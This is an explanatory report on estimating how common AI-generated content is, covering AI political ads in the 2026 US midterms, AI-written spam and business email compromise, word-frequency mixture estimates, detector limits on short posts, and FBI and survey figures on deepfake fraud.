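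Three figures of about one in four for TikTok measure different things. Science Feedback found that 25% of assessed posts were misleading and that 24% of the misleading ones used AI. Stanusch and colleagues found AI imagery in about 25% of search results, whether or not it misled anyone. Much of what they found under #trump and #zelensky was satire, including politicians as toddlers. This may help explain why they found labels or other disclosures on about half of TikTok's AI content, since people who use AI for jokes have less reason to hide it than people who use it to create fake doctors.

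SIMODS falls between the two kinds of measurement. On most of the platforms, it collected posts through a search, then drew a sample for fact-checkers to review, giving posts with more views a higher chance of selection. Science Feedback argues that weighting by views protects the result when a platform ranks misleading posts low in its search results, because a popular post is still likely to be drawn. This protection applies only to posts that the search returns.

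## The 2026 US midterms: tracking AI-generated political advertisements

When researchers sample social media posts, their choice of search terms can change the result. Paid political advertising in the United States is easier to measure because companies track it commercially. One of them, AdImpact, records election advertisements on television and online and estimates what sponsors spent on each one. Researchers can therefore compare AI-generated advertisements with a total, which incident databases don't provide.

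The Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026) uses AdImpact data to put advertising spending on House, Senate and governor races at $2.98 billion between January 2025 and 9 August 2026. Local broadcast television received 46%, streaming and internet-connected television 26%, online platforms such as Facebook and YouTube 14%, and local cable 12%. The project, a research group at Wesleyan University, began publishing a count of AI-generated advertisements in May 2026.

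### How the project finds AI advertisements

According to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), its staff find AI advertisements by following news reports about them, searching for advertisements with an AI disclaimer, looking for AI visuals in their regular viewing, and using reports from AdImpact. When a coder flags an advertisement, the team confirms it before adding it to the list. The numerator therefore depends on someone noticing AI, unlike the denominator.

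The Wesleyan Media Project calls its totals an undercount. Michael Franz, one of its directors, said in its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) that the staff catch obvious deepfakes but miss subtler uses of AI. His example of an obvious deepfake was an advertisement in the Maine governor's race that showed a Republican candidate holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back.

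Some uses of AI in political advertising can't be seen in the finished advertisement. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) cites a survey in which 83% of political professionals said they used AI tools for work at least once a week, up from 59% a year earlier. Their uses include drafting scripts and analysing data. Counting every advertisement with an AI-drafted script might take in a large share of all political advertising.

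The spending figure is the cost of running the advertisements, not the cost of the AI in them. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, notes that the AI content can range from a generated handshake that replaces stock footage to the likeness of a candidate. The full cost of running an advertisement counts toward the total even if only one shot is AI-generated.

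### About 2% of spending

The project's first count, in late May, found 33 advertisements that had cost at least $19.7 million. By 4 September it had found 164, at a cost of just under $80 million. Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) raised the total to $137 million for 220 advertisements up to 11 October. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) summarised a report from the journalism institute Poynter and put spending at more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle. The project's own figure for 2024 was under $50,000, which fits that ratio, so the $187 million is probably an update of the same count.

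The shares below, calculated from published figures, are approximate because most of the totals for all advertising cover different dates from the AI counts.

| AI count | AI advertisements | Spending on them | Closest total for all advertisements | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | $19.7 million | just under $2 billion, to 24 May | 1% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | $2.98 billion, to 9 August | under 2.7% |
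| 11 October | 220 | $137 million | over $7 billion, to 25 October | about 2% or more |
| After the election | – | $187 million | $11.2 billion, to 3 November | 1.7% |

The September share is too high because its total leaves out almost four weeks of advertising, while the October share is too low because its total, from Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), includes two extra weeks. Cameron's *Republicans pour billions into ads amid midterm wipeout fears* (2026) gives AdImpact's estimate of $4.01 billion for all of October, or about $130 million a day. Subtracting 14 days at that rate from the Wesleyan total leaves about $5.2 billion, which would raise the October AI share to 2.6%.

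Cameron's $11.2 billion, also from AdImpact, seems to cover a wider range of races than the project's total. It is $4.2 billion more than that total was nine days earlier, but nine days at October's average rate would add only about $1.2 billion. If the project's total had grown by that amount, to $8.2 billion, the $187 million would be 2.3% of it.

The AI advertisements that the project could identify accounted for about 2% of spending. Their share of the number of advertisements can't be calculated without a matching count of all the different advertisements that ran.

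Spending is a rough way to weight advertisements by exposure, since sponsors generally pay more to reach more people. However, it leaves out views that nobody paid for, and it excludes ordinary posts altogether, such as the AI images in the Canadian study. A count of paid advertisements would also exclude a picture that Texas governor Greg Abbott posted in June, which showed what appeared to be a female version of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate. According to Google's AI tool Gemini, Google AI had generated or edited most or all of the picture.

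### More AI, more advertising or more searching

Spending on identified AI advertisements rose sevenfold between late May and mid-October. Spending on all advertisements roughly tripled over the same period, which explains much of the increase. The AI share of spending also rose, from 1% to between 2% and 2.6%.

Better searching may explain part of that rise. In May, the project's staff had only just started checking advertisements for AI themselves and had not yet checked all those already on air. They relied mainly on news reports, disclaimers and obvious deepfakes, which they defined as videos of someone doing or saying something that never happened. By September they were also looking for other AI visuals. Some of the 131 advertisements they added over the summer may therefore have first run before the May count.

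Travis Ridout, another of the project's directors, said in May that 20 of the first 33 advertisements had premiered since the start of April. This is some evidence of real growth, but a search that begins in spring will also find spring advertisements more easily than older ones, especially if it relies on news coverage.

The share did not clearly rise after early September. It was under 2.7% then and no more than about 2.6% in mid-October, so more advertising overall could account for the whole $57 million increase between the two counts. The publication dates made the growth look more sudden than it was. Ridout and Franz (2026) still used the $80 million figure in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, published on 6 October, nine days before the project announced $137 million.

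More thorough searching can't explain the difference from 2024. In May 2026 the project described its AI count as a new line of analysis, so it probably searched less thoroughly in the 2024 cycle. But even if it missed 99% of the spending in that cycle, the true figure would have been under $5 million, compared with at least $137 million by October 2026.

### Disclaimers

No federal law requires political advertisers to disclose their use of AI. Greenwood reports that 30 states require some kind of disclaimer. Texas bans political deepfakes only in the 30 days before an election, so advertisers were free to run them for most of the campaign. A 2025 bill would have required disclosure there (Texas Tribune, 2026).

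In May, 48% of the advertisements on the project's list (about 16) had a disclaimer. The share fell to 31% (about 51) in September and 27% (about 59) in October, so only about 8 of the 56 advertisements added between September and October had one.

This doesn't show that advertisers became less open, because searching for disclaimers finds only the advertisements that have them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI advertisements carry a disclaimer. If the staff find 90% of the labelled ones and 10% of the unlabelled ones, their list will contain 90 of each, giving an apparent disclosure rate of 50% when the true rate is 10%. As the staff get better at spotting unlabelled advertisements, the apparent rate will fall even if advertisers behave as before. Because labelled advertisements are easier to find, the true rate in 2026 was probably below 27%.

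Advertisers also spent more on each unlabelled advertisement, about $550,000 on average, compared with $350,000 for each one with a disclaimer. Unlabelled advertisements made up 69% of the September list but 78% of the spending.

### The gap between the parties

Republican candidates and groups sponsored 70% of the AI advertisements counted in May, 80% in September and 81% in October, when they accounted for 88% of the spending on such advertisements. After the election, Deck put the Republican share of AI advertisements at 90%. Democratic sponsors accounted for 18% in May and 12% in October, and independents and issue groups for the rest. AdImpact estimates that Republicans spent $1.9 billion on all political advertising in October, 47% of that month's total, so the overall volume of Republican advertising does not alone explain their share of AI advertisements.

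Ridout attributes the gap to Republicans' more favourable view of AI. He told Rogelberg that Republican voters were more likely to respond neutrally or favourably to AI advertisements because their leaders had supported the industry.

Notability bias could also widen the gap. Suppose each party makes 200 AI advertisements, and 150 of the Republican ones but only 25 of the Democratic ones are deepfakes of an opponent. The others use AI for backgrounds and similar details. If the project finds 90% of the deepfakes and 10% of the others, it will list 140 Republican advertisements and 40 Democratic ones. Republicans will seem responsible for 78% of AI advertisements, although both parties made the same number.

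This bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the parties. In the survey of political professionals, which did not depend on anyone spotting AI in an advertisement, more Republicans than Democrats reported using AI every day. But the survey covered all kinds of work, so it doesn't show how large the gap in advertising was.

The same bias affects what campaigns appear to use AI for in their ads. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) reported in June that campaigns used AI almost exclusively to attack opponents. But the press is more likely to cover an ad that shows an opponent saying something they never said than one that puts a generated sunset behind the sponsor's own candidate.

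### How many of the advertisements were deceptive

The project counts advertisements that use AI, whether or not they mislead anyone. The share of these advertisements without a disclaimer is a poor measure of how many are deceptive, as several advertisements about Talarico show.

In June a conservative group, Citizens for Sanity, published a video of Talarico in a dress like Julie Andrews's in *The Sound of Music*, singing a parody of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children. Few viewers are likely to have mistaken it for real footage, but *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) found that it misrepresented his views. In the song he lists changing children's gender among his favourite things, but he had said he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. A viewer could recognise the video as fake and still form a false belief about his policy.

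Another advertisement from the group showed him rolling out a welcome mat at the border. He had once said the border should have a welcome mat and a lock on the door, but the advertisement left out the lock. That omission would have been just as misleading in an advertisement made without AI.

In March, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, released a video of a lifelike AI-generated Talarico in front of a Texas flag, reading out real posts he had written years earlier. Talarico never filmed the video. Reuters (2026) noted that the label "AI-generated" appeared in the lower right-hand corner in type that was easy to miss. A study that counted every labeled ad as honest would therefore include one of the most realistic fakes of the campaign.

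An advertisement from the campaign of Ken Paxton, Talarico's Republican opponent, combined the two approaches. It showed an AI-generated Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon, which looks like caricature, while giving a monologue on God and gender that the real Talarico never gave.

To count the deceptive advertisements, reviewers would have to judge separately whether each one shows an event that did not happen, whether an ordinary viewer would believe the footage, and whether its claims are false. With only 220 advertisements, this would be manageable. Without such a review, the $137 million is an estimate of spending on advertisements that contain AI, and the share spent on deception could be small or most of the total.

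Greenwood reports a poll in which 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to use AI to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said. The poll did not measure how often an advertisement had fooled voters.

### Effects on voters

After the election, Javaid (2026) was sceptical about the advertisements' effect on voters in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Talarico, one of the candidates most often deepfaked in advertisements, won his race, and Republicans, who had bought most of the AI advertisements, lost heavily.

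These results make a large effect in the Republicans' favour less likely, but they don't rule out a small one. Talarico might have won by more without the advertisements. Republicans also lost races across the country for reasons that had nothing to do with AI, and polls had predicted large losses. The AI share of spending doesn't measure the advertisements' effect. To isolate that effect, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and did not see the advertisements, ideally by deciding at random who saw them.

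Some experts who worry about AI advertising are more concerned about trust than about votes. Ridout thinks voters may stop believing anything they see, including what is true. Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said in the Axios article *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that Americans were already losing faith in elite institutions to tell them what is true and that AI makes this worse. Election results are poor evidence of this harm because it could affect voters on both sides.

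## Malicious email: estimating the share of text written by AI

An email written by a chatbot usually looks like any other, whereas people can spot many AI-generated advertisements by eye. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) estimated how often criminals use AI to write malicious emails. The researchers, from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda, examined hundreds of thousands of emails that Barracuda detected between February 2022 and April 2025. The paper's earlier title, *Do Spammers Dream of Electric Sheep?*, appears on Hao's website.

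Asaf Cidon and other researchers estimated that by April 2025 AI had generated at least 51% of the spam but about 14% of the business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain money. Cidon told Columbia Magazine (*The Deepfake Scam Era Is Upon Us. Here’s How to Get Ready*, 2026) that criminals often break into a company's network first to study its finances and current deals. Writing the email is a small part of that work, which may be why AI is less common in these emails.

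The two results are easy to merge by mistake. OECD's *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails* (2025) states that AI writes over half of "all spam and malicious emails", and Greenberg makes a similar claim in *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated*. If business email compromise made up more than about 3% of the emails in the two categories, AI would have written less than half of the total. The 51% figure is also not a share of scams, because spam can include unwanted advertising that deceives nobody.

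### Email from before ChatGPT

Nobody can be certain whether AI wrote a particular email, but detectors can be calibrated on email sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Almost no spam can have come from a chatbot before then, so nearly everything a detector flags in that email is a false positive. Hao and colleagues calibrated three detection methods this way and also tested them on AI emails they generated. With all three methods, the share of email flagged as AI-written rose steadily after ChatGPT's release. The researchers call their published estimates conservative because they come from the most precise of the three methods.

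*AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports that the team trained a model on spam from before ChatGPT. A fair estimate of the model's false-positive rate has to come from pre-ChatGPT emails left out of training, because a model usually does better on examples it was trained on.

The older email shows how often a detector wrongly flagged human writing in 2022. The rate may have changed by 2025, because people who read a lot of AI text may start to write like it. Spammers also change their subjects and templates, and a single new template that resembles AI writing could produce thousands of false positives. The rate also depends on the mix of writers. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), a paper on detecting AI text, notes that detectors tend to flag the work of non-native English speakers.

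This weakness casts much more doubt on the estimate for business email compromise than on the finding that AI writes a large part of spam. Suppose the detector flagged 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise in April 2025, and by then wrongly flagged 10% of human-written email. The correction used earlier for image detectors then puts the AI-written share of spam at 46% or more, but the minimum for business email compromise falls to about 4%.

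### Emails the filter missed

The study covers only email that Barracuda detected. Cidon thinks polished English probably helped criminals get past spam filters. If so, AI wrote a larger share of the malicious emails that reached inboxes than of those in the study. Suppose criminals send 1,000 human-written scams and 1,000 AI-written ones, and a filter stops 95% of the first group and 80% of the second. AI would then have written about 46% of the scams the filter caught (800 of 1,750) and 80% of those that reached inboxes (200 of 250).

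| Invented data | Human-written | AI-written | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Stopped by the filter | 950 | 800 | 46% |
| Delivered | 50 | 200 | 80% |

A researcher who saw only the stopped emails would report that AI wrote 46% of the scams, although it wrote 80% of those that people received. If the filter caught AI emails more easily than human-written ones, the researcher would instead overestimate AI's share of the scams that people received.

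The 51% is also a share of emails, not of criminals, and a few prolific spammers using a chatbot could account for much of it. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) shows spam messages that seem to be reworded versions of one another, and suggests that attackers were testing which wording worked best.

The detectors cannot distinguish a scam that AI invented from one that AI only edited. Barracuda found that the AI-generated emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than human-written ones, but conveyed no more urgency. It concluded that attackers were mainly using AI to refine their emails rather than change their tactics.

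### Estimating a share without classifying any message

Another method estimates the AI share of a whole collection without deciding which messages AI wrote. It treats the collection as a mixture of human and AI text. If α is the share that AI wrote or edited, then for any word

observed frequency = (1 − α) × human frequency + α × AI frequency,

where each frequency is the share of documents that contain the word. Solving for α gives

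α = (observed frequency − human frequency) ÷ (AI frequency − human frequency).

*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) gives a real example with the word "these", which has become more common since ChatGPT's release. In December 2025 it appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts. The researchers expected 33% without AI, based on the trend from 2018 to 2022.

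The frequency of "these" in AI-assisted abstracts is unknown. If it were 67% (an invented figure), α would be (50 − 33) ÷ (67 − 33), or 50%. Out of 1,000 abstracts, 165 of the 500 human ones and 335 of the 500 AI-assisted ones would contain "these". The word is too common in human writing to identify any single abstract as AI-assisted, but the share can still be calculated from its overall frequency. If every AI-assisted abstract contained "these", α would be (50 − 33) ÷ (100 − 33), or about 25%. This is the lowest value that fits the data, because the AI frequency cannot exceed 100%.

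With many words, each would suggest a slightly different α. A common solution is to calculate how probable each sentence's words would be in human text (P_H) and in AI text (P_A), then choose the α that maximises

sum over all sentences of log[(1 − α) × P_H + α × P_A].

This is the value under which the observed sentences are most probable.

### Complaints, press releases and job advertisements

In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to texts from January 2022 to September 2024. The texts included 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 537,413 corporate press releases and 15,919 United Nations press releases.

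The researchers tested the method on mixtures of older human texts and AI-generated ones in known proportions. It consistently overestimated the AI share, usually by two or three percentage points. For complaints, it estimated 1.8% when the mixture contained no AI text and 17.1% when the true share was 15%. The last column below shows the estimates adjusted using these published tests.

| Texts | Date | Estimated AI share | Approximate share after adjustment |
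|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer complaints | August 2024 | 17.7% | 16% |
| Press releases on Newswire | September 2024 | 23.8% | 21% |
| Press releases on PRNewswire | September 2024 | 16.5% | 13% |
| UN press releases | Third quarter of 2024 | 13.7% | 11% |

They also examined 304.3 million job advertisements on LinkedIn up to October 2023. The share was 3% to 4% overall, but 14.1% among small firms founded after 2015.

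These are shares of sentences, not documents. The 17.7% could mean that about 18% of consumers had AI write their whole complaint, or that every consumer used it for about 18% of their sentences. It also doesn't measure deception, since someone who asks a chatbot to help with a complaint about a bank may be telling the truth.

Liang and colleagues call their results a lower bound because the method misses AI text that people have heavily edited or that closely imitates human writing. Their tests used mixtures prepared by the researchers, so they could not show how much of this text the method misses in practice. This also makes the trend hard to interpret. The AI share of complaints rose from a false-positive level of 1.5% to 15.3% by August 2023, then hardly grew for a year. Either most people willing to use AI had already started, or text from newer models had become harder to recognise.

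### How much the word frequencies matter

To estimate the AI frequencies, researchers usually have a model write or rewrite sample texts, so the result depends on which model and instructions they choose. Holzwarth and colleagues point to two earlier studies of the same computer science abstracts from early 2024, which estimated AI shares of 35% and 18%. *Beyond Via* (2026) extends the equation to several models and sets of instructions, each with its own share. This should help if researchers include the models and instructions that people actually used, but criminals do not publish their instructions.

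The human frequencies can be wrong too. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) compares estimates based on a single human baseline with estimates based on a separate baseline for each country and academic field. It also applies the method to publications from 2021, when any AI share it finds should be an error. A study of scam email would need similar checks, because criminals in different countries may have written differently before they had chatbots.

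Holzwarth and colleagues avoid guessing the AI frequencies. From 379 words that became more common after ChatGPT's release, they select a set large enough that nearly every AI-assisted text should contain at least one word from it. The AI frequency for the set is then close to 100%, so the lowest possible α is close to the true α. In simulations with known shares, the estimates were within two percentage points of the true share.

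They applied the method to about 1.2 million biomedical papers and found signs of AI assistance in 89% of those from December 2025 and in 68% of their abstracts. Neither figure is comparable with Liang and colleagues' share of sentences, because a long text gives its author more chances to use AI and counts as AI-assisted even if only one paragraph is. When the researchers looked only at random 255-word passages from the methods sections, the estimate for those sections fell from 54% to 32%.

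The estimate can also vary greatly with the set of words used. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) reports an AI share of 81.1% for 2026 with a set selected by Holzwarth and colleagues' rule, and 45.3% with another set. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) uses a simpler measure, how many more papers contain certain words than earlier trends would predict. Its three groups of words gave surpluses of 5.9%, 7.8% and 11.2% of papers from 2024, while the names of three colours, included as a control, gave 0.6%. Such surpluses underestimate AI use, because some papers would have contained the words anyway and some AI-assisted papers don't contain them.

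All these methods depend on knowing how people would have written without AI. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that their projection from 2018–2022 becomes less reliable each year. Some people pick up words that AI uses often, which makes the estimate too high, and others deliberately avoid them, which makes it too low. The researchers think both effects are small compared with direct AI editing. Their high figures are more believable because over 70% of respondents to a 2025 survey said they used AI for writing assistance. Estimates for spam are unlikely to get similar support, because spammers probably won't be surveyed.

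### Short social media posts

Many detectors add up small pieces of evidence from each word, so a short text gives them less evidence. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested several on texts cut to 50 words, with thresholds meant to limit false positives to 1%. The share of AI texts that Fast-DetectGPT caught fell from 72% to 32%. Another detector, RADAR, went from catching 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of the human texts. If AI had written 10% of a collection of such texts, Fast-DetectGPT would flag about 4% of the collection and RADAR about 62%. A third detector, Binoculars, remained stable at every length.

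Detectors perform worse on real posts than one might expect from these averages. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had AI models imitate real users of Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages. The messages averaged about 150 characters. They scored each detector by how often it rated a random AI message as more likely to be AI-generated than a random human one. Existing detectors scored between 0.60 and 0.70, where guessing would score 0.5.

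Detectors that the team trained on its own imitations scored 0.96 to 0.97, but only about 0.72 on messages from real Twitter bots. An earlier study had identified those bots from messages that gave them away, so more careful bots may be even harder to detect.

Deliberate rewording can make AI-written text harder to detect. *Attacking Only Half the Data* found that replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms worked best against detectors that rely on word probabilities, but barely affected trained classifiers. *CrisisFake* (2026), which tests detectors on posts about disasters, cites evidence that training a model on people's social media posts can also make its output much harder to detect.

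*How Short Is Too Short?* proposes that a detector should report "not enough text" when a passage is too short to judge. This is sensible when a wrong answer could lead to an accusation, but it would leave a prevalence study without a result for many posts. The paper also cites a test of 13 detectors on 135,389 pairs of documents, in which false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. A mixture estimate may suit short posts better because it pools weak evidence from thousands of them, but it requires reliable word frequencies for that kind of post.

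### Whether AI makes the emails more deceptive

A rise in AI-written email does not necessarily mean that more people are deceived. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) tested phishing emails on 101 participants. 54% of recipients clicked a link in the emails written by AI, the same share as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary scam emails. If the participants were divided evenly among the study's four types of email, only about 25 received each type, too few to rule out a sizeable difference between AI and the experts. The result still suggests that AI can match a skilled human, which matters because most spammers are not experts and do not research each target.

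*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* describes a much larger experiment, with 7,700 participants. The researchers collected information about each person through web searches and had AI write an email based on it. These emails had almost three times the click rate of generic ones, whether the generic ones were written by a person or by AI. The personal details therefore seem to have mattered more than the quality of the prose. A text detector would give equal weight to a personalised email and a generic one with corrected spelling, so the 51% does not measure how much AI has increased the number of victims.

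## Fraud: complaints, victim surveys and security companies' figures

Researchers can count victims of AI-enabled fraud by collecting complaints to the authorities or by surveying people. Security companies count the attacks that their products detect, whether or not anyone is deceived. The results differ enormously. In the United States, the FBI received about 22,000 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, while a company survey published in March 2026 implies that about 67 million adults had received a deepfake call within a year.

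### Complaints to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes reports of online crime from the public. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses. The FBI labelled 22,364 of the complaints "AI Related", with losses of $893 million. It has no comparable figures for 2023 or 2024, so the data cannot yet show a trend.

| Type of complaint, 2025 | All complaints | AI-related | AI share of complaints | AI share of losses |
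|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Tech support fraud | 47,794 | 574 | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | 1.0% |

A complaint gets the label if it contains a reference to AI. FBI analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and add descriptive data, but the definition does not require them to confirm that the criminal used AI. The label could therefore cover someone who lost money to a fake company that promised profits from AI trading, even if the criminals used no AI themselves. Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses, so such cases could make a large difference to the total. The AI-related complaints also include crimes other than fraud, such as 763 complaints of harassment or stalking.

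The FBI's breakdown of AI-related complaints by crime type adds up to 13,496, which leaves 8,868 complaints unaccounted for. The breakdown of all complaints has a similar gap, of about 240,000.

The label probably misses far more cases than it wrongly includes. Hao and colleagues estimated that AI wrote about 14% of the business email compromise messages they examined from April 2025. If AI wrote the same share of the emails behind the FBI's 24,768 complaints, about 3,500 complaints would involve AI-written email, but only 135 mention AI. Even a 4% share would give about 1,000. The two sets of emails differ, because Hao and colleagues studied messages that a filter had detected. Still, victims have little reason to mention AI when they report a well-written email.

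The FBI similarly argues that many victims of investment fraud don't realise how far AI may be involved. It says the gap between $632 million in AI-related losses and more than $8 billion in total losses demonstrates this. The claim is plausible, but the gap doesn't demonstrate it, because the same gap would appear if most of these frauds had not used AI.

Age may also affect who mentions AI. The label applies to 2.7% of complaints from people aged 17 or younger, compared with 1.6% of those from people aged 60 and over. Criminals may use AI more often against the young, or young people may be quicker to suspect it. The older group still suffered 39% of the AI-related losses.

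### Victims who don't complain

Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) shows how few victims contact the federal authorities. In January and February 2026, Gallup surveyed 5,173 American adults from a panel it recruits mainly by dialling random telephone numbers. It defined a scam as being deceived into losing money, and its detailed questions were about scams in 2025. The funders included banks, Meta and AT&T, but Gallup published the wording of its main questions and the calculation behind its estimate of losses.

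The survey found that 5.8% of adults, or about 15 million people, had personally been scammed in 2025. Victims or members of their households said they had reported 13% of scams to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or federal law enforcement. Many more had told a bank. Of those who said the victim had not reported the scam at all, 75% said the victim didn't expect to get the money back by reporting it, and 58% said the victim wasn't sure where to report it.

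Gallup estimated the total loss by multiplying the share of adults scammed by the number of adults and by the average loss:

0.058 × 267.2 million × $4,371 = about $68 billion.

The FTC received reports of $16 billion in fraud losses in 2025. Gallup's estimate of losses has a wide 95% interval, from $33 billion to $114 billion, because a few large losses strongly affect the average. Even the low end is about twice the FTC's total.

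Complaints to the FBI overrepresent expensive frauds. Victims told the federal authorities about 20% of scams that cost $2,000 or more, but only 3% of those that cost less than $125. The average loss per complaint to the FBI was $20,699, while half the scams in Gallup's survey cost $500 or less. Dividing the FBI's $893 million by 13% therefore wouldn't give the true loss to AI fraud.

Respondents told Gallup that 12% of the scams had involved AI or a deepfake, more than five times the share of FBI complaints that mention AI. Part of the difference is probably because Gallup asked about AI directly, while the FBI counts only complaints that mention it. Twelve percent of 15 million victims would be about 1.8 million people. The percentage comes from only 472 respondents whose households had been scammed, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 2.3 million.

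The larger problem is that respondents had to judge for themselves whether the scammer had used AI. In an experiment summarised by Indicator, Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned 220 voices. Listeners judged a real voice and its clone to be the same person almost 80% of the time, and correctly identified synthetic recordings about 60% of the time. In another experiment, 1,200 people judged 20 clips each, and their average accuracy was between 65% and 81%, depending on the set of recordings. These listeners knew that some of the voices might be fake, whereas a frightened parent answering the telephone has had no such warning.

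### How a survey turns 1% into 4%

A survey's estimate falls when people fail to recognise AI, but it can rise much more when people who never encountered AI mistakenly report that they did. Some respondents misread the question, click the wrong answer, include something that happened two years ago, or mistake an ordinary recorded message for a deepfake. These errors affect the estimate in the same way as an image detector's false positives.

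Suppose 1% of people are victims and all of them say so in a survey, while 3% of everyone else says yes by mistake. The survey will report a rate of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.03, or about 4%, and about three-quarters of the apparent victims will be mistaken.

| 10,000 respondents (invented data) | Victims who say yes | Others who say yes | Survey result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% are victims | 100 | 297 | 4.0% |
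| 1% are victims, but half don't know it | 50 | 297 | 3.5% |
| 40% are victims | 4,000 | 180 | 41.8% |

The same 3% error rate quadruples the figure for a rare event but barely changes the figure for a common one. When the event is rare, almost everyone in the sample is a non-victim who could wrongly report it, and very few are victims who could fail to report it. In the middle row, half the victims are unaware of the fraud, yet the survey's figure is still more than three times the true share.

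### "One in four Americans"

In Hiya's *State of the Call 2026* (2026), one in four Americans said they had received an AI voice scam call in the previous year. Hiya, which sells protection against unwanted calls, surveyed more than 12,000 people in six countries. Its announcement does not give the American sample size or the wording of the question. Another 24% of Americans weren't sure they could tell a deepfake from a real call. Hiya adds the two groups together to say that nearly half the population has either encountered AI voice fraud or can't recognise it.

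Mistakes could easily produce such a result. Americans in Hiya's survey received an average of 9.9 unwanted calls a week, or about 515 a year. Even if none of those calls were deepfakes, a quarter of people would make at least one mistake a year if they took one call in every 1,800 for a deepfake. If they answered only a tenth of the calls, one mistake in about 180 answered calls would have the same effect. Criminals do clone voices, so some of the reports are certainly true. But people who were fooled by a good clone would not have reported it, and the survey can't show whether there were more of these missed deepfakes or more false reports.

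In an earlier Hiya survey, from January 2025, a quarter of UK consumers said they had received a deepfake call in the past year, according to Which?'s *Deepfake phone calls*. Two in five of those people had been scammed, and a third of those scammed seem to have lost money. Hiya put the average loss at £13,342. With about 55 million adults in Britain, that comes to roughly 1.8 million victims and £24 billion in losses, or more than $30 billion. Gallup's estimate for scams of every kind in the United States, which has almost five times as many adults, is $68 billion, so the British figures are very unlikely to all be right.

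Truecaller, which makes a caller-identification app, reports a similar result in *AI Scams Are Breaking the Way America Talks* (2026). In its survey of 1,614 American adults, 29.7% said they had received a deepfake voice call within a year and 24.8% said they had lost money. The figure for losses is about four times Gallup's figure for one year, and close to the 24% who told Gallup they had been scammed at any time in their adult lives. The surveys differ this much even though losing money is much easier to recognise than a synthetic voice. This suggests that Truecaller's sample, its questions or respondents' memory of dates inflated the result, and the same problem would affect its figure for deepfake calls.

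Other publications have dropped Hiya's qualifications. The headline of the Which? article gives the figure as "a quarter of scam calls" instead of a quarter of consumers. Someone who received 100 scam calls, one of them a deepfake, would be counted among those consumers even though only 1% of their scam calls were deepfakes. The OECD monitor, which records news events, filed the American survey as an incident titled *AI Deepfake Voice Scams Target 1 in 4 Americans*, and the summary presents the respondents' belief as fact.

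### 62% of organisations

Gartner (2025), a company that sells research and advice to businesses, surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders in North America, Asia-Pacific, Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and found that 62% of organisations had experienced a deepfake attack. Gartner's *Why CIOs Can’t Ignore the Rising Tide of Deepfake Attacks* (2025) specifies that this means at least one attack in the previous 12 months that involved social engineering (tricking people into giving access or money) or exploited automated processes. The figure would therefore include attempts that an employee recognised and reported. ITPro's *Generative AI attacks are accelerating at an alarming rate* reports that 44% of the leaders described a deepfake audio call with a supposed employee and 36% a video call.

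These respondents probably understand deepfakes better than the public does, though they still depend on what their staff tell them. Counting organisations rather than employees makes a bigger difference to the result. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 employees, each with a one in 1,000 chance of receiving a deepfake call in a year. The chance that at least one of them receives a call is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%. Gartner's result is therefore compatible with a risk of about 0.1% per employee. It also doesn't measure how many attacks succeeded. Working out how often businesses lose money this way would require the number of attacks on each organisation and the outcome of each one.

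### Surveys about sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes are a different kind of abuse from fraud, but they show that a survey can work better when respondents know firsthand whether something was faked. People who find a nude image of themselves usually know whether they posed for it, so mistaken reports should be less common than for telephone calls. However, people who never learn that an image exists cannot report it.

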